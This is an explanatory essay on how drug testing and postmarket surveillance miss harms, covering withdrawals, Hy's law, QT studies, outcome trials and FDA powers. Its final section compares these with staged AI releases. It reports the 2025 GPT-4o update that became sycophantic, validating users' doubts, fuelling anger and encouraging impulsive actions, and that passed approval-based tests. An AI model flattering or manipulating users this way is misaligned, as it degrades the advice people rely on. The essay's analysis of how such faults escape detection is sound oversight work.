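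| Median interval in years (range of the middle half) | All 462 products | 286 products launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report | 8 (2–20) | 4 (1–10) |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 (1–15) | 3 (0–8) |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 (6–34) | 10 (3–19) |

The median intervals for drugs launched after 1960 do not add up to the median total, because the drug in the middle can differ between the intervals and the total. Suppose three drugs take 1, 4 and 15 years to produce a first report, and then 20, 3 and 0 years to leave the market. The medians are 4 and 3 years, which sum to 7, but the totals are 21, 7 and 15 years, with a median of 15.

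Troglitazone, rofecoxib and cerivastatin all produced signals much sooner than the typical drug on this list, probably partly because they sold so quickly. A rare harm appears sooner when more people take the drug. The measures also differ, since the table for the four drugs includes signals known only to the company or the regulator, whereas Onakpoya and colleagues required a published report.

For 330 of the 462 withdrawn products (71%), case reports were the best evidence available before the withdrawal. The evidence scale used in the study groups case-control studies with case reports, so the share resting on case reports alone may be somewhat lower. The share in this combined category fell from 85% for products launched in the 1950s to 64% for the 1990s and 35% (9 of 26) for 2000 to 2008.

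Only 43 products were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country. Regulators and companies withdrew 309 products somewhere in Europe but only 63 in Africa, where few countries had well-developed systems for monitoring drugs. The researchers did not know where each product had been sold, so some of the gap may come from drugs that were never sold in Africa.

Worldwide withdrawals tended to be quick. In a companion review, *Worldwide withdrawal of medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (2016), the same team examined 40 of them and found a median of one year between the first report and withdrawal. The manufacturer acted first in 27 and a regulator in only seven. A company can stop selling its drug everywhere at once, while a regulator can remove it from only one market. One exception was aprotinin, which can cause severe allergic reactions and stayed on sale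 for 43 years after the first report.

### Why faster reports did not bring faster withdrawals

The more recent a drug's launch, the sooner the first report of harm tended to appear. But Onakpoya and colleagues found no consistent fall in the time from that report to withdrawal for drugs launched after 1960. That time was also no shorter for drugs whose first report came early than for those whose first report came late.

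It appears to be hard to decide whether a drug caused a harm, and regulators appear to have no agreed standard for when to act. Researchers often don't follow up a case report with a formal study. When the FDA orders a study after approval, it may wait a long time for the results. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, reports that many such studies are behind schedule or overdue.

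Another, simpler reason may be that regulators wait for cases to accumulate, however early the first one is published. Suppose a regulator needs ten cases before it will act, and one occurs every four months, so the tenth occurs in month 40. If a doctor publishes the first case immediately, the regulator acts 36 months after the first report. If nobody publishes anything until month 24, it acts 16 months after the first report. The earlier report doesn't protect patients any better, because the regulator acts in month 40 either way. Earlier reports would help only if they led someone to look for more evidence, as the first reports about RotaShield did.

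The researchers also found that the time from launch to withdrawal had shortened, but part of this trend must be an artefact. Their search covered withdrawals only up to 2013, so a drug launched in 2005 could be on the list only if it had lasted eight years or less. The same problem affects their finding that, from 1985 onwards, more than 80% of withdrawals came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half across the whole list.

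### How often approved drugs run into trouble

*Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (Lasser, Allen and colleagues, 2002) found that about one in ten new American drugs later received a boxed warning or left the market. That raw share understates the long-run risk because some of the drugs had only recently been approved.

The researchers corrected for this with the Kaplan–Meier method, which estimates the risk in each year from the drugs that have been on sale that long, then combines the years. Suppose 2 of 100 drugs run into trouble in their first year. Only 50 of the others have been on sale long enough to enter a second year, and 2 of those run into trouble during it. The raw share is 4%, but the estimated risk over two years is

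$$1-0.98\times 0.96\approx 5.9\%$$

For the real drugs, the method gave a 20% chance of a new boxed warning or withdrawal within 25 years, and a 4% chance of withdrawal alone. Half of the withdrawals came within two years of the drug's introduction, far sooner than the ten-year median in Onakpoya's review. But Lasser's team had only 16 withdrawals and could not include any drug that lasted more than 25 years.

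Lasser's group later extended the count to 748 drugs approved up to 2009. Half of the boxed warnings came after a drug had been on the market for 12 years, according to The Hospitalist. In the earlier study, half of all boxed warnings and withdrawals had come within seven years. The two measures differ slightly, but longer observation would be expected to find later problems. The follow-up, *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014), also compared drugs approved before and after a 1992 law meant to speed up FDA reviews. Within 16 years of approval, 21.2 per 100 of the earlier drugs and 26.7 per 100 of the later ones had a new boxed warning or had left the market. The researchers could not establish that faster review caused the difference.

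Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They counted boxed warnings, withdrawals and the FDA's public safety communications, and found at least one for 71 drugs (32%). The first came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Safety problems were about twice as frequent among drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant for serious diseases based on a surrogate endpoint. They were also 1.9 times as frequent among drugs approved close to the FDA's deadline, but drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many as those with longer reviews.

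Three newer sets of drugs have had even fewer safety withdrawals. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* covers American drugs for rare diseases. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers cancer drugs, and *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) covers new medicines in the European Union.

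| Study | Drugs and approval years | Share with a later safety problem | Safety withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasser and colleagues | 548, 1975–1999 | 10.2% (boxed warning or withdrawal) | 16 (2.9%) |
| *Era of faster FDA drug approval* | 748, 1975–2009 | 15.2% (boxed warning only) | 32 (4.3%) |
| Downing and colleagues | 222, 2001–2010 | 32.0% (boxed warning, withdrawal or safety communication) | 3 (1.4%) |
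| *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* | 214, 1999–2018 | 14.5% (boxed warning or suspension) | 0 |
| Mooghali and colleagues | 52, 2011–2020 | 69.2% (any of these, or an ordinary new warning) | 2 (3.8%) |
| Bouwman and colleagues | 498, 2011–2023 | Not counted | 1 (0.2%) |

The percentages in the third column depend mostly on what each team chose to count. Among the cancer drugs, for example, only 11.5% received a new boxed warning.

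### What the counts leave out

These studies cover only harms that someone noticed. If Merck had not run large trials of rofecoxib for other purposes, the drug might have looked safe for years longer. Mooghali's team found later safety actions for 12 of the 13 cancer drugs whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses, but for only 24 of the other 39. The safety analyses may have uncovered more harm, though the FDA may also have asked for them for drugs it was already worried about.

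Harms from recent drugs have also had less time to emerge. Bouwman's team checked the status of its 498 medicines in October 2025, when the newest had been on sale for about two years. The team concludes from the single safety withdrawal that Europe's plans for monitoring new drugs have been adequate. This conclusion is too strong, because the team also found that companies now test new medicines on fewer people. The median fell from about 1,900 people for medicines approved in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 onwards. Less testing should leave more harms to be discovered after approval, so the lack of withdrawals could mean that nobody has found them yet.

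The reasons companies give for withdrawals are another weakness. Companies gave commercial reasons for withdrawing 41 of the 42 medicines that had left the European market. In *US postmarketed drug removals*, Bindel and Seifert (2026) found 166 drugs removed from the American market since 1955, 88 by their makers and 78 by the FDA. They point out that a maker may stop selling a drug for business reasons when side effects have helped make it unpopular, and that makers often give no exact reason.

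Whether a dangerous drug is withdrawn also depends on how many people take it and what else they could take. A cancer drug can stay on sale with side effects that would get a headache pill withdrawn. Countries also differ on whether and when to withdraw a drug. The antibiotic trovafloxacin was withdrawn in another country over liver damage in June 1999, according to a statement published with Lasser's study, but Senior dates its American withdrawal to 2006. Fifteen drugs that the FDA has withdrawn are still on sale in at least one EU country.

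### Bendectin

Some withdrawn drugs may not have been harmful. Bendectin was a morning sickness pill whose final version combined the antihistamine doxylamine with vitamin B6. The FDA approved the original version in 1956. Slaughter, Hearns-Stokes and colleagues (2014), in *FDA Approval of Doxylamine–Pyridoxine Therapy for Use in Pregnancy*, report that up to a quarter of pregnant American women took Bendectin at its peak.

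From the late 1960s, letters in medical journals linked Bendectin to birth defects, and the reports frightened people because thalidomide was a recent memory. But if a quarter of all pregnant women take a harmless pill, about a quarter of babies with birth defects will have mothers who took it. In a country with millions of births, that is thousands of apparent cases. The reports were therefore very weak evidence without a comparison group.

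In September 1980 the FDA's advisers reviewed 13 studies of Bendectin that compared groups. Eleven found no link with birth defects, and two suggested a weak one with heart defects and cleft palate. The advisers concluded unanimously that the data did not show an association. By then the first major lawsuit had reached court, and by 1983 more than 300 were pending. The maker, Merrell Dow, stopped selling the drug that year and gave financial reasons. Its insurance premiums had risen to $10 million a year, while Bendectin brought in only $13 million.

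Later evidence mostly supported the advisers. McKeigue, Lamm and colleagues pooled 27 studies in *Bendectin and birth defects*. Slaughter's team cites this analysis and an earlier one as finding that the drug does not cause malformations. In *Bendectin and birth defects. II*, Kutcher, Engle and colleagues (2003) compared national rates of specific defects from 1970 to 1992 with sales of the drug, and found that the rates did not change in step as the drug disappeared from the market.

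That comparison is good evidence against a large effect. If a quarter of pregnant women took Bendectin and it doubled the risk of some defect, the national rate of that defect would have been 25% higher than without the drug, and would have fallen by a fifth when women stopped taking it. If the drug raised the risk by only 20%, the rate would have fallen by about 5%, which ordinary variation could hide.

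Losing the drug harmed women with severe morning sickness. American hospital admissions for nausea and vomiting in pregnancy rose from 7 per 1,000 live births in 1974–1980 to 15 or 16 in 1981–1987. At about 3.7 million births a year, that is roughly 30,000 extra admissions annually. Other causes could have contributed, but *The Leading Concerns of American Women with Nausea and Vomiting of Pregnancy* reports no similar rise in Canada, where the combination stayed on sale. Slaughter's team also mentions anecdotal reports of women who had abortions because they feared the drug had harmed the fetus.

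The FDA approved the same combination again in 2013, under the name Diclegis, but some doubts remain. *Vitamin B6 in nausea and vomiting of pregnancy*, a recent review, describes a large Quebec study that linked the combination to a higher risk of malformations, including spina bifida. Scientific American's *New Study Raises Concerns About Morning Sickness Drug* reports that a reanalysis of an early trial found missing data and a high dropout rate. One observational study does not outweigh the many that found no link, but a small increase in a particular defect is hard to rule out.

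Onakpoya's list may contain similar mistakes, since most of its withdrawals were based on case reports. A regulator that acts sooner, on weaker evidence, will stop some harms earlier but also take more harmless drugs away from people who need them.

### Two cases since 2020

The one safety withdrawal in Bouwman's study was ingenol mebutate (Picato), a gel for actinic keratoses (rough patches of sun-damaged skin). European regulators approved it in 2012, and it left the market eight years later, after evidence emerged that skin cancer was more common among people who used it. During development, 1,165 people had used the gel, none for more than three days. Testing it on more people would not have revealed a cancer that took years to appear unless researchers had kept examining them long after treatment. Sun-damaged skin is already prone to cancer, so a doctor who saw one case would have had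 little reason to blame the gel.

The second case is still in dispute. The FDA approved avacopan (Tavneos), a drug for a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, in October 2021. Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy group, notes that trials had already shown a risk to the liver and that the label mentioned it. On 16 January 2026, four years and three months after approval, the FDA asked the drug's owner, Amgen, to withdraw it. Amgen refused 12 days later (Amgen, 2026).

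At the end of March the FDA announced that it had found 76 cases of liver injury that avacopan had probably caused, including eight deaths. In April it formally proposed to withdraw approval, but mainly on the grounds that the original analysis of the main trial did not show that the drug worked, and that the applicant had changed the result without disclosing this.

Amgen was still contesting the withdrawal in July 2026. It said it knew of no deaths from liver injury among more than 8,000 American patients. Most of the reported liver injuries were in Japan, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *FDA warns of drug-induced liver injury risk with Amgen's Tavneos after deaths* (2026). Even if no American death went unreported, the true death rate could be as high as about 1 in 2,700, by the rule of three.

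## Changes to drug testing made after these cases, and whether they work

Regulators have changed drug testing several times since the four withdrawals, usually by requiring a measurement that would have exposed a harm they had already seen. Some of the new tests have good records, but these are hard to interpret because a drug that never reaches the market leaves little evidence of whether it was dangerous.

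### Screening for early liver injury

Hy's law helps with harms too rare to appear in a trial, such as troglitazone's liver failures. Senior describes the software that FDA reviewers use to apply it. The program plots each trial participant's highest ALT level against their highest bilirubin level, so the points for people above both limits land in the upper right corner. A reviewer can click on a point to see how that person's liver tests changed over time, then read a doctor's account of the case. In one trial of almost 4,000 people, a patient with a suspicious pattern turned out to have undiagnosed pancreatic cancer and to be taking the comparison drug, warfarin.

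Hy's law has kept several drugs off the American market. Two of about 1,000 people in trials of the blood-pressure drug dilevalol met the law's criteria, and the FDA did not approve the drug. A study in Portugal, where dilevalol was on sale, recorded fatal liver injury. In trials of tasosartan, another blood-pressure drug, a single case met the criteria. The FDA asked for much more trial data and the developer gave up, so nobody found out whether tasosartan was dangerous.

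Senior reported in 2014 that no drug the FDA had approved since the end of 1997 had been withdrawn because of serious liver toxicity. In his abstract he made a broader claim, which his table of withdrawals contradicts. *Emerging Tools to Support DILI Assessment in Clinical Trials* (2025), by Amirzadegan, Tesfaldet and other FDA scientists, makes a similar claim with different limits.

| Claim | Does it still hold in 2026? |
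|---|---|
| No withdrawals for liver toxicity since 1997 (Senior's abstract) | It never did: bromfenac left the market in 1998, troglitazone in 2000 and trovafloxacin in 2006 |
| No such withdrawals among drugs approved after 1997 (Senior's main text) | Not since September 2025, when Ocaliva left the market |
| No removals since 2000 for severe, unpredictable injury to liver cells (Amirzadegan and colleagues) | Only if it excludes older drugs such as trovafloxacin |

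Ocaliva (obeticholic acid) treats primary biliary cholangitis, a disease that slowly damages the liver. The FDA approved it in 2016 because it improved the results of a liver test, a surrogate endpoint. The FDA also required a further trial. Among suitable patients, 7 of 81 on the drug needed a liver transplant, compared with 1 of 68 on placebo (FDA, 2024, *Serious liver injury being observed in patients without cirrhosis taking Ocaliva*). The maker withdrew the drug at the FDA's request (Myshko, 2025, *Intercept Withdraws Ocaliva from Market After FDA Raises Safety Concerns*).

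Hy's law could not have given a clear warning about Ocaliva, because it works only if patients' liver tests are close to normal at the start. Amirzadegan and colleagues describe a trial of 92 people with severe chronic liver disease in which 30 exceeded both of the law's limits before treatment. Fatty liver disease is now so common that trials of drugs for diabetes or high blood pressure may have the same problem.

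Avacopan could become another exception. BioSpace's *FDA ties Amgen's rare inflammatory disease drug to eight deaths* reports that seven of the 76 liver injuries involved the disappearance of bile ducts, which Hy's law was not designed to predict. The European Union revoked the drug's authorisation in August 2026, according to *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol* (Kansteiner, 2026). But regulators object mainly to the trial data, so a count of liver-related withdrawals might omit avacopan.

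Luck probably does not explain the record up to 2014. The FDA approved roughly 400 new drugs from 1998 to 2013. If each had a 1% chance of being withdrawn for liver damage under the old approach, the chance of no such withdrawals would be $0.99^{400}$, or about 2%. This calculation somewhat overstates the case against luck, because the newest drugs had been on sale for only about a year. Senior was also unsure whether the improvement came from the software or from reviewers' greater awareness of the problem.

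A drug can also injure the liver and stay on the market. Senior lists the antibiotic telithromycin among drugs that can cause irreversible liver damage within a month. The FDA approved it in 2004 and removed two of its three approved uses in 2007, but left it on sale.

Regulators also have to act on the warnings that testing produces. Barbehenn and Wolfe's *Comments on FDA Draft Guidance for Industry*, written for Public Citizen, gives the example of the antibiotic trovafloxacin. In a 28-day trial, 14 of 140 patients had raised liver enzymes that the FDA's medical reviewer attributed to the drug, and studies in dogs had found dying liver cells. The agency approved it anyway in December 1997, and by the end of 2004 had received reports of 58 liver failures.

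### Why a good test can be mostly wrong

Many researchers would like a single blood test for drug-induced liver injury. Senior shows how accurate it would have to be. Suppose that a test detects every case and has 95% specificity, meaning that it correctly clears 95% of people without the injury. If doctors use it on 100,000 people, and 1 in 1,000 has the injury, it will correctly flag 100 people and wrongly flag 5% of the other 99,900, or 4,995. The share of positive results that are correct is

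$$\frac{100}{100+4{,}995}\approx 2\%$$

The specificity would have to be 99.99% for about 90% of positive results to be correct. Hy's law comes closer to this than a single enzyme test, but it requires a doctor to rule out other causes for every flagged patient. That is practical for the few people flagged in a trial, but much less practical across all users of a drug. Senior partly blames false alarms for the failure of routine monitoring, because patients and doctors tire of repeated tests that find nothing.

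### Testing for disturbed heart rhythm

Between 1997 and 2001, at least four drugs left the market because they could cause torsades de pointes, a fast and sometimes fatal heart rhythm, according to *25 Years of Cardiac Ion Channel QSAR*. One was the antihistamine terfenadine (Seldane). The body normally converts almost all of it into a safer substance, fexofenadine, but some medicines block the enzyme that does this. Companies now sell fexofenadine instead.

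All four drugs block the hERG channel, which lets potassium out of heart cells as they recover after each beat. Blocking it slows this recovery and lengthens the QT interval, a measurement on an electrocardiogram. Torsades is too rare for most trials to detect, but a drug that blocks the channel lengthens the QT interval in many people. Researchers can therefore measure the average effect in a few dozen healthy volunteers.

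Under ICH guidelines in place since 2005, developers should test for hERG blocking in cells and QT changes in animals, then measure the QT interval in people. In the standard human study, volunteers take a placebo, the new drug at a dose that produces unusually high blood levels, and an antibiotic known to lengthen the interval slightly. If the study fails to detect the antibiotic's effect, it is not sensitive enough to clear the new drug. The drug passes only if the upper end of the confidence interval for its average effect is below 10 milliseconds.

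Suppose the effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. With 40 volunteers who each take both the drug and a placebo, the standard error is $10/\sqrt{40}\approx 1.6$ milliseconds, and the one-sided 95% upper limit is about 2.6 milliseconds above the observed average. A drug with an observed effect of 3 milliseconds would pass easily.

Three FDA scientists report in *FDA's insights* (Ji, Johannesen and Garnett, 2025) that no drug has left the American market because of torsades since the guidelines took effect. This seems to refer only to drugs that went through the new tests. *Computational cardiology and risk stratification for sudden cardiac death* reports that propoxyphene, an old painkiller, left the market in 2010 because of its effects on heart rhythm, when an estimated 10 million Americans had prescriptions for it.

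The human studies now need fewer volunteers because researchers can relate each volunteer's QT interval to the amount of drug in the blood. This method uses more of the data and has reduced the median study size by 35% to 67%, depending on the design. The study of nirmatrelvir, the antiviral in Paxlovid, needed only ten volunteers, with laboratory and monkey data as support.

The larger harm may come from developers abandoning drugs before testing them in people. Gintant (2016) cites an estimate that as many as 60% of new molecules test positive for hERG blocking. Many of these may be safe. Verapamil, a heart drug, strongly blocks hERG but does not cause torsades, because it also blocks other channels, which compensates. *Recent developments in the science of proarrhythmic cardiac safety of new drugs* (2016) reports that the guidelines ended work on potentially important compounds. Nobody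 knows how many patients this harmed. Chemists can sometimes alter a molecule so that it no longer blocks hERG, and then patients lose little.

Since 2013, researchers have been developing tests that cover several heart channels at once, which should reduce false alarms. The FDA can still approve a drug that lengthens the QT interval in people, as it did with the painkiller oliceridine.

### Heart-outcome trials for diabetes drugs

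Neither screen would have detected rofecoxib's harm, because the drug caused ordinary heart attacks with no such early sign. The direct way to detect an increase in heart attacks is to run a trial large enough to count them. In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug related to troglitazone, and found 43% more heart attacks than in the comparison groups. The confidence interval for the relative risk was 1.03 to 1.98.

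In December 2008 the FDA set two limits for new diabetes drugs. Before approval, the upper end of the confidence interval for the relative risk of serious heart and circulatory events had to be below 1.8. If it was above 1.3, the company generally had to run a trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3.

Rofecoxib's approval data would have failed the 1.8 limit when compared with placebo but met it when compared with other painkillers, so whether the drug passed would have depended on which comparison the FDA required.

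The two limits require very different amounts of data. With equal groups and $D$ events in total, the logarithm of the relative risk has a standard error of about $2/\sqrt{D}$. For a harmless drug to have a 90% chance of passing a limit $m$, a trial needs

$$D\approx\left(\frac{2\times(1.96+1.28)}{\ln m}\right)^2$$

A limit of 1.8 requires about 120 events, and a limit of 1.3 requires about 610. If 2% of patients have an event each year, 610 events require about 30,500 person-years, or about 10,000 people followed for three years. Companies therefore enrolled many people who already had heart disease, and some trials cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

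| Trial and drug | People | Relative risk of heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death (95% confidence interval) | Other result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAVOR-TIMI 53, saxagliptin | 16,492 | 1.00 (0.89–1.12) | 27% more hospital admissions for heart failure |
| EMPA-REG OUTCOME, empagliflozin | 7,020 | 0.86 (0.74–0.99) | 38% fewer cardiovascular deaths |
| LEADER, liraglutide | 9,340 | 0.87 (0.78–0.97) | 22% fewer cardiovascular deaths |
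| CANVAS, canagliflozin | 10,142 | 0.86 (0.75–0.97) | About twice as many amputations |

The requirement was meant to detect harm, but its most valuable result was evidence that some of these drugs save lives. Empagliflozin also reduced hospital admissions for heart failure by 35%, and doctors now prescribe it for heart failure in people without diabetes. The FDA had approved these drugs based on blood sugar, a surrogate that showed neither the benefits nor the harms.

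The trials did not show that any new diabetes drug increased the combined risk of heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death. The original alarm about rosiglitazone also looked weaker. In 2013 the FDA lifted most of its restrictions on the drug after a re-examination of a large trial did not confirm the excess of heart attacks. In 2018 the agency's advisers voted 10 to 9 to keep the requirement.

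In March 2020 the agency issued a draft that dropped both limits. It asked instead for at least 4,000 person-years on the drug before approval, including 1,500 people treated for a year and 500 for two. It also asked for minimum numbers of older patients and patients with heart or kidney disease. The one-year figure is 15 times the minimum in ICH E1. With an equally large control group and a 2% yearly event rate, 4,000 person-years would usually be enough to rule out a relative risk of about 1.7, but not 1.3. It would probably also have been too little to detect empagliflozin's survival benefit.

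### Testing drug combinations

Cerivastatin caused its worst injuries when taken with another drug, a combination that Bayer tested too late. Testing every combination is impossible, because even 1,000 drugs form 499,500 pairs. Under ICH M12, a guideline adopted in 2024, developers should instead test the main routes by which the body handles drugs.

Researchers first mix the drug with liver enzymes in the laboratory to find out which ones break it down and which ones it blocks. They do the same for proteins that carry drugs into and out of cells. If one enzyme appears to account for at least a quarter of the drug's removal, they generally give volunteers the drug with and without a strong blocker of that enzyme. If the new drug might block an enzyme, they test it with a second drug that the enzyme breaks down.

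If an enzyme removes a fraction $f$ of a drug and a second medicine blocks it completely, exposure rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

Completely blocking an enzyme that removes a quarter of a drug raises the drug's level to 1.33 times normal. In Bayer's tests of CYP3A4 blockers, cerivastatin levels rose by 40% to 50%. If the blockers stopped the enzyme almost completely, it was removing only about 30% of the drug, and the rest had to leave by some other route. Under the M12 guideline, Bayer would have had to look for that route. Gemfibrozil is the standard strong blocker for testing CYP2C8, the other main enzyme that breaks down cerivastatin, so the modern procedure would very probably have found the interaction between the two drugs before launch.

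These studies often need no more than a few dozen volunteers, and they can make a risky drug usable. Paxlovid includes ritonavir because it blocks CYP3A4, which keeps nirmatrelvir in the blood longer. This can also raise many other medicines to dangerous levels, but doctors know which ones and can stop or adjust them.

M12 covers only interactions that change the amount of a drug in the body. Taking aspirin with the anticoagulant warfarin can cause bleeding even if neither changes the other's level, because they interfere with clotting in different ways. The tests also cannot cover a route of interaction that nobody has discovered, and a study of two drugs may not predict what happens to an elderly patient taking eight. There is no withdrawal record comparable to the one for QT testing, partly because regulators usually respond to an interaction by issuing a warning rather than withdrawing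 the drug.

### The power to order studies and warnings

Before 2008, the FDA could ask for a new warning or a safety study after approving a drug, but it usually had to negotiate with the company. The agency's main threat was to withdraw the drug altogether. Rofecoxib's label did not include the VIGOR results until about two years after Merck had them. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 was meant to shorten such delays.

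Under the Act, the FDA can order a study if it learns of a possible serious risk. It must first conclude that spontaneous reports and its system for searching health records would not be enough, and it can order a clinical trial only if an observational study would not be enough either. If the FDA requests a label change, the company has 30 days to propose new wording or object. Discussions normally last at most another 30 days, and the FDA can then order the change within 15 days, so the whole process should take about two and a half months. Fines for a continuing violation can reach $10 million, which is small compared with rofecoxib's yearly sales.

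The FDA still regularly requires label changes. In November 2026, it told the makers of 12 diabetes and weight-loss drugs to warn of a rare eye condition (Coffey, 2026, *FDA orders new eye risk be listed on a dozen GLP-1s*). Liraglutide, which belongs to this class, had passed a heart-outcome trial of more than 9,000 people, so a drug can pass a large trial and still need a new warning about a rarer harm.

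Companies have a mixed record of completing postapproval studies. *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (Woloshin et al., 2017) followed 614 studies that the FDA had required or companies had promised in 2009 and 2010. After five to six years, 54% were complete, 25% were under way or delayed, and 20% had not started. That is better than before the Act, when companies had not begun more than half of their promised trials, but patients still take the drugs while the studies are unfinished.

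Trials are also harder to run once a drug is on sale. In the Ocaliva trial, the one placebo patient who needed a transplant had switched to the commercial product two years earlier. If enough placebo patients do this, the two groups receive similar treatment and the trial can miss a real harm. Intercept withdrew Ocaliva in the US more than nine years after its approval, and European regulators had revoked their approval the year before, according to Fierce Pharma's *Intercept, after many setbacks, pulls liver disease drug Ocaliva in US*.

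### The cost of waiting

More testing before approval protects patients from bad drugs, but it also delays their access to good ones. Empagliflozin shows how much harm the delay can do. In its outcome trial, which enrolled people with diabetes and heart disease, 28.6 per 1,000 died each year on placebo and 19.4 on the drug. If 100,000 such patients had to wait an extra year for the drug, about 920 more of them would die that year. By comparison, the FDA attributed 66 deaths to troglitazone over its whole time on the market.

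Whether the extra year is worthwhile depends on what it might reveal. Suppose it has a 5% chance of exposing a fatal harm that would otherwise remain hidden for three years of sales. If the number of users stays the same, the delay saves lives only if that harm kills more than

$$\frac{0.0092}{0.05\times 3}\approx 6\%$$

of users each year. A drug that dangerous would almost certainly reveal itself in ordinary trials. For an eleventh diabetes pill that is no better than the other ten, the delay costs hardly any lives, and even a harm as rare as troglitazone's would justify it.

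Regulators cannot do this calculation reliably in advance. When the FDA approved empagliflozin in 2014, it knew that the drug lowered blood sugar but not that it saved lives. The trial that later showed this was run largely because of the 2008 requirement. Early estimates of a drug's benefit can also be wrong. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Practolol turned out to cause serious damage to the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew the tablets. Wardell was wrong about practolol, but he was probably right about the harm of delaying this class of drugs, since others of the same type did save lives after heart attacks.

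Critics who think the FDA is too slow argue that its incentives favour caution, because the public can identify people killed by an approved drug more easily than people who died waiting for one. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster reviews under the 1992 law saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons cut this gain by no more than about 56,000. These estimates suggest that faster review saved more years of life than it lost, but the estimate of harm leaves out dangerous drugs that stayed on sale.

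Those who think the agency approves drugs too quickly cite the higher rate of boxed warnings and withdrawals among drugs approved after that law, and cases like trovafloxacin, where reviewers had seen signs of liver harm. Trovafloxacin is a strong example because other antibiotics were available, so waiting for another liver study would have done patients little harm.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, concluded that the answer depends on the disease. They calculated what risk of approving an ineffective drug would minimise total harm to patients, and compared it with the usual 2.5%. The best figure was 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly. The calculation does not cover rare harms.

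## How staged AI releases can miss harms in the same ways

Some AI outputs are too complex to check by reading, so users judge them by trial results, as regulators judge drugs. Suppose a delivery company asks an AI system to rewrite the program that schedules its 200 trucks. The new program is 40,000 lines long, and nobody at the company can tell by reading it whether it works well. The company runs it on five trucks for two weeks, finds that parcels arrive sooner, and extends it to the whole fleet.

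That trial could miss harms in the same four ways as the drug trials. If the program saves time by leaving out drivers' rest breaks, a company that measures only delivery times will not notice the missing breaks. Five trucks over 14 days make 70 truck-days. Even if there are no serious accidents in that time, the true rate could be as high as one in every 23 truck-days, or about nine a day across the fleet. The company would attribute a modest rise in minor scrapes to chance. A trial in June also gives no evidence about the December rush.

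Some AI outputs don't need a trial. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof step by step, and a reader can look up a quotation. People resort to trials when an output's value depends on what happens after they act on it, as with a business plan or marriage advice.

Developers also judge whole models by their consequences. They cannot tell from a model's billions of internal numbers how it will behave with millions of users, so they release it in stages, first to a small group and then more widely if the results look acceptable.

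### From offline tests to everyone

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's release stages. OpenAI published it after an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT, had gone through all of them and then gone wrong.

| Stage | What OpenAI examined | Result for the April 2025 update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (sets of test questions, with no users involved) | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
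| Spot checks by expert staff | How the model behaved in open-ended use | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide | No evaluation tracked flattery |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

An A/B test normally assigns users at random to the old or the new version, which makes it the closest of these stages to a phase 3 trial. Its control group uses an older product, as in the VIGOR trial of rofecoxib. The test can therefore show whether the new model is better or worse than the last one, but not how either affects people compared with using no chatbot.

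### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough of this behaviour to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

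OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more answers like those that score well. The fuller account three days later explained that the update had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the added score, along with other changes, weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

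The A/B test then measured much the same thing, since it also counted users' ratings and preferences. Users' immediate approval is a surrogate endpoint for whether the model is good for them. Lowering blood sugar, another surrogate, does not usually make a patient sicker, but flattery can raise approval while making the advice worse. The fault OpenAI needed to detect may therefore have improved the test result. With more users, the test would have measured approval more precisely and made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

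OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company was researching emotional reliance, but none of this work had become a condition of release. Some expert testers were worried about the model's tone and style, though they did not name sycophancy as the problem. Despite their unease, OpenAI released the update, which had good test results. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

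Frances Kelsey made the opposite choice about thalidomide, but the law required the maker to show that the drug was safe. OpenAI set its own standard and could decide what counted as meeting it.

Otherwise the case only loosely resembles thalidomide. Thalidomide's worst harm could appear only in pregnancies, whereas OpenAI tested its update on ordinary users, and anyone who read enough of the conversations could have seen the flattery. It was detected in days, while thalidomide's harm took four years. OpenAI's accounts also include no count of people injured, so the case is good evidence that staged tests can miss a behaviour but much weaker evidence of how much harm followed.

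Quick detection helped less because the update was released so fast. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and the update went from a small test to all of them in about two days. By comparison, troglitazone reached 1.92 million Americans in three years.

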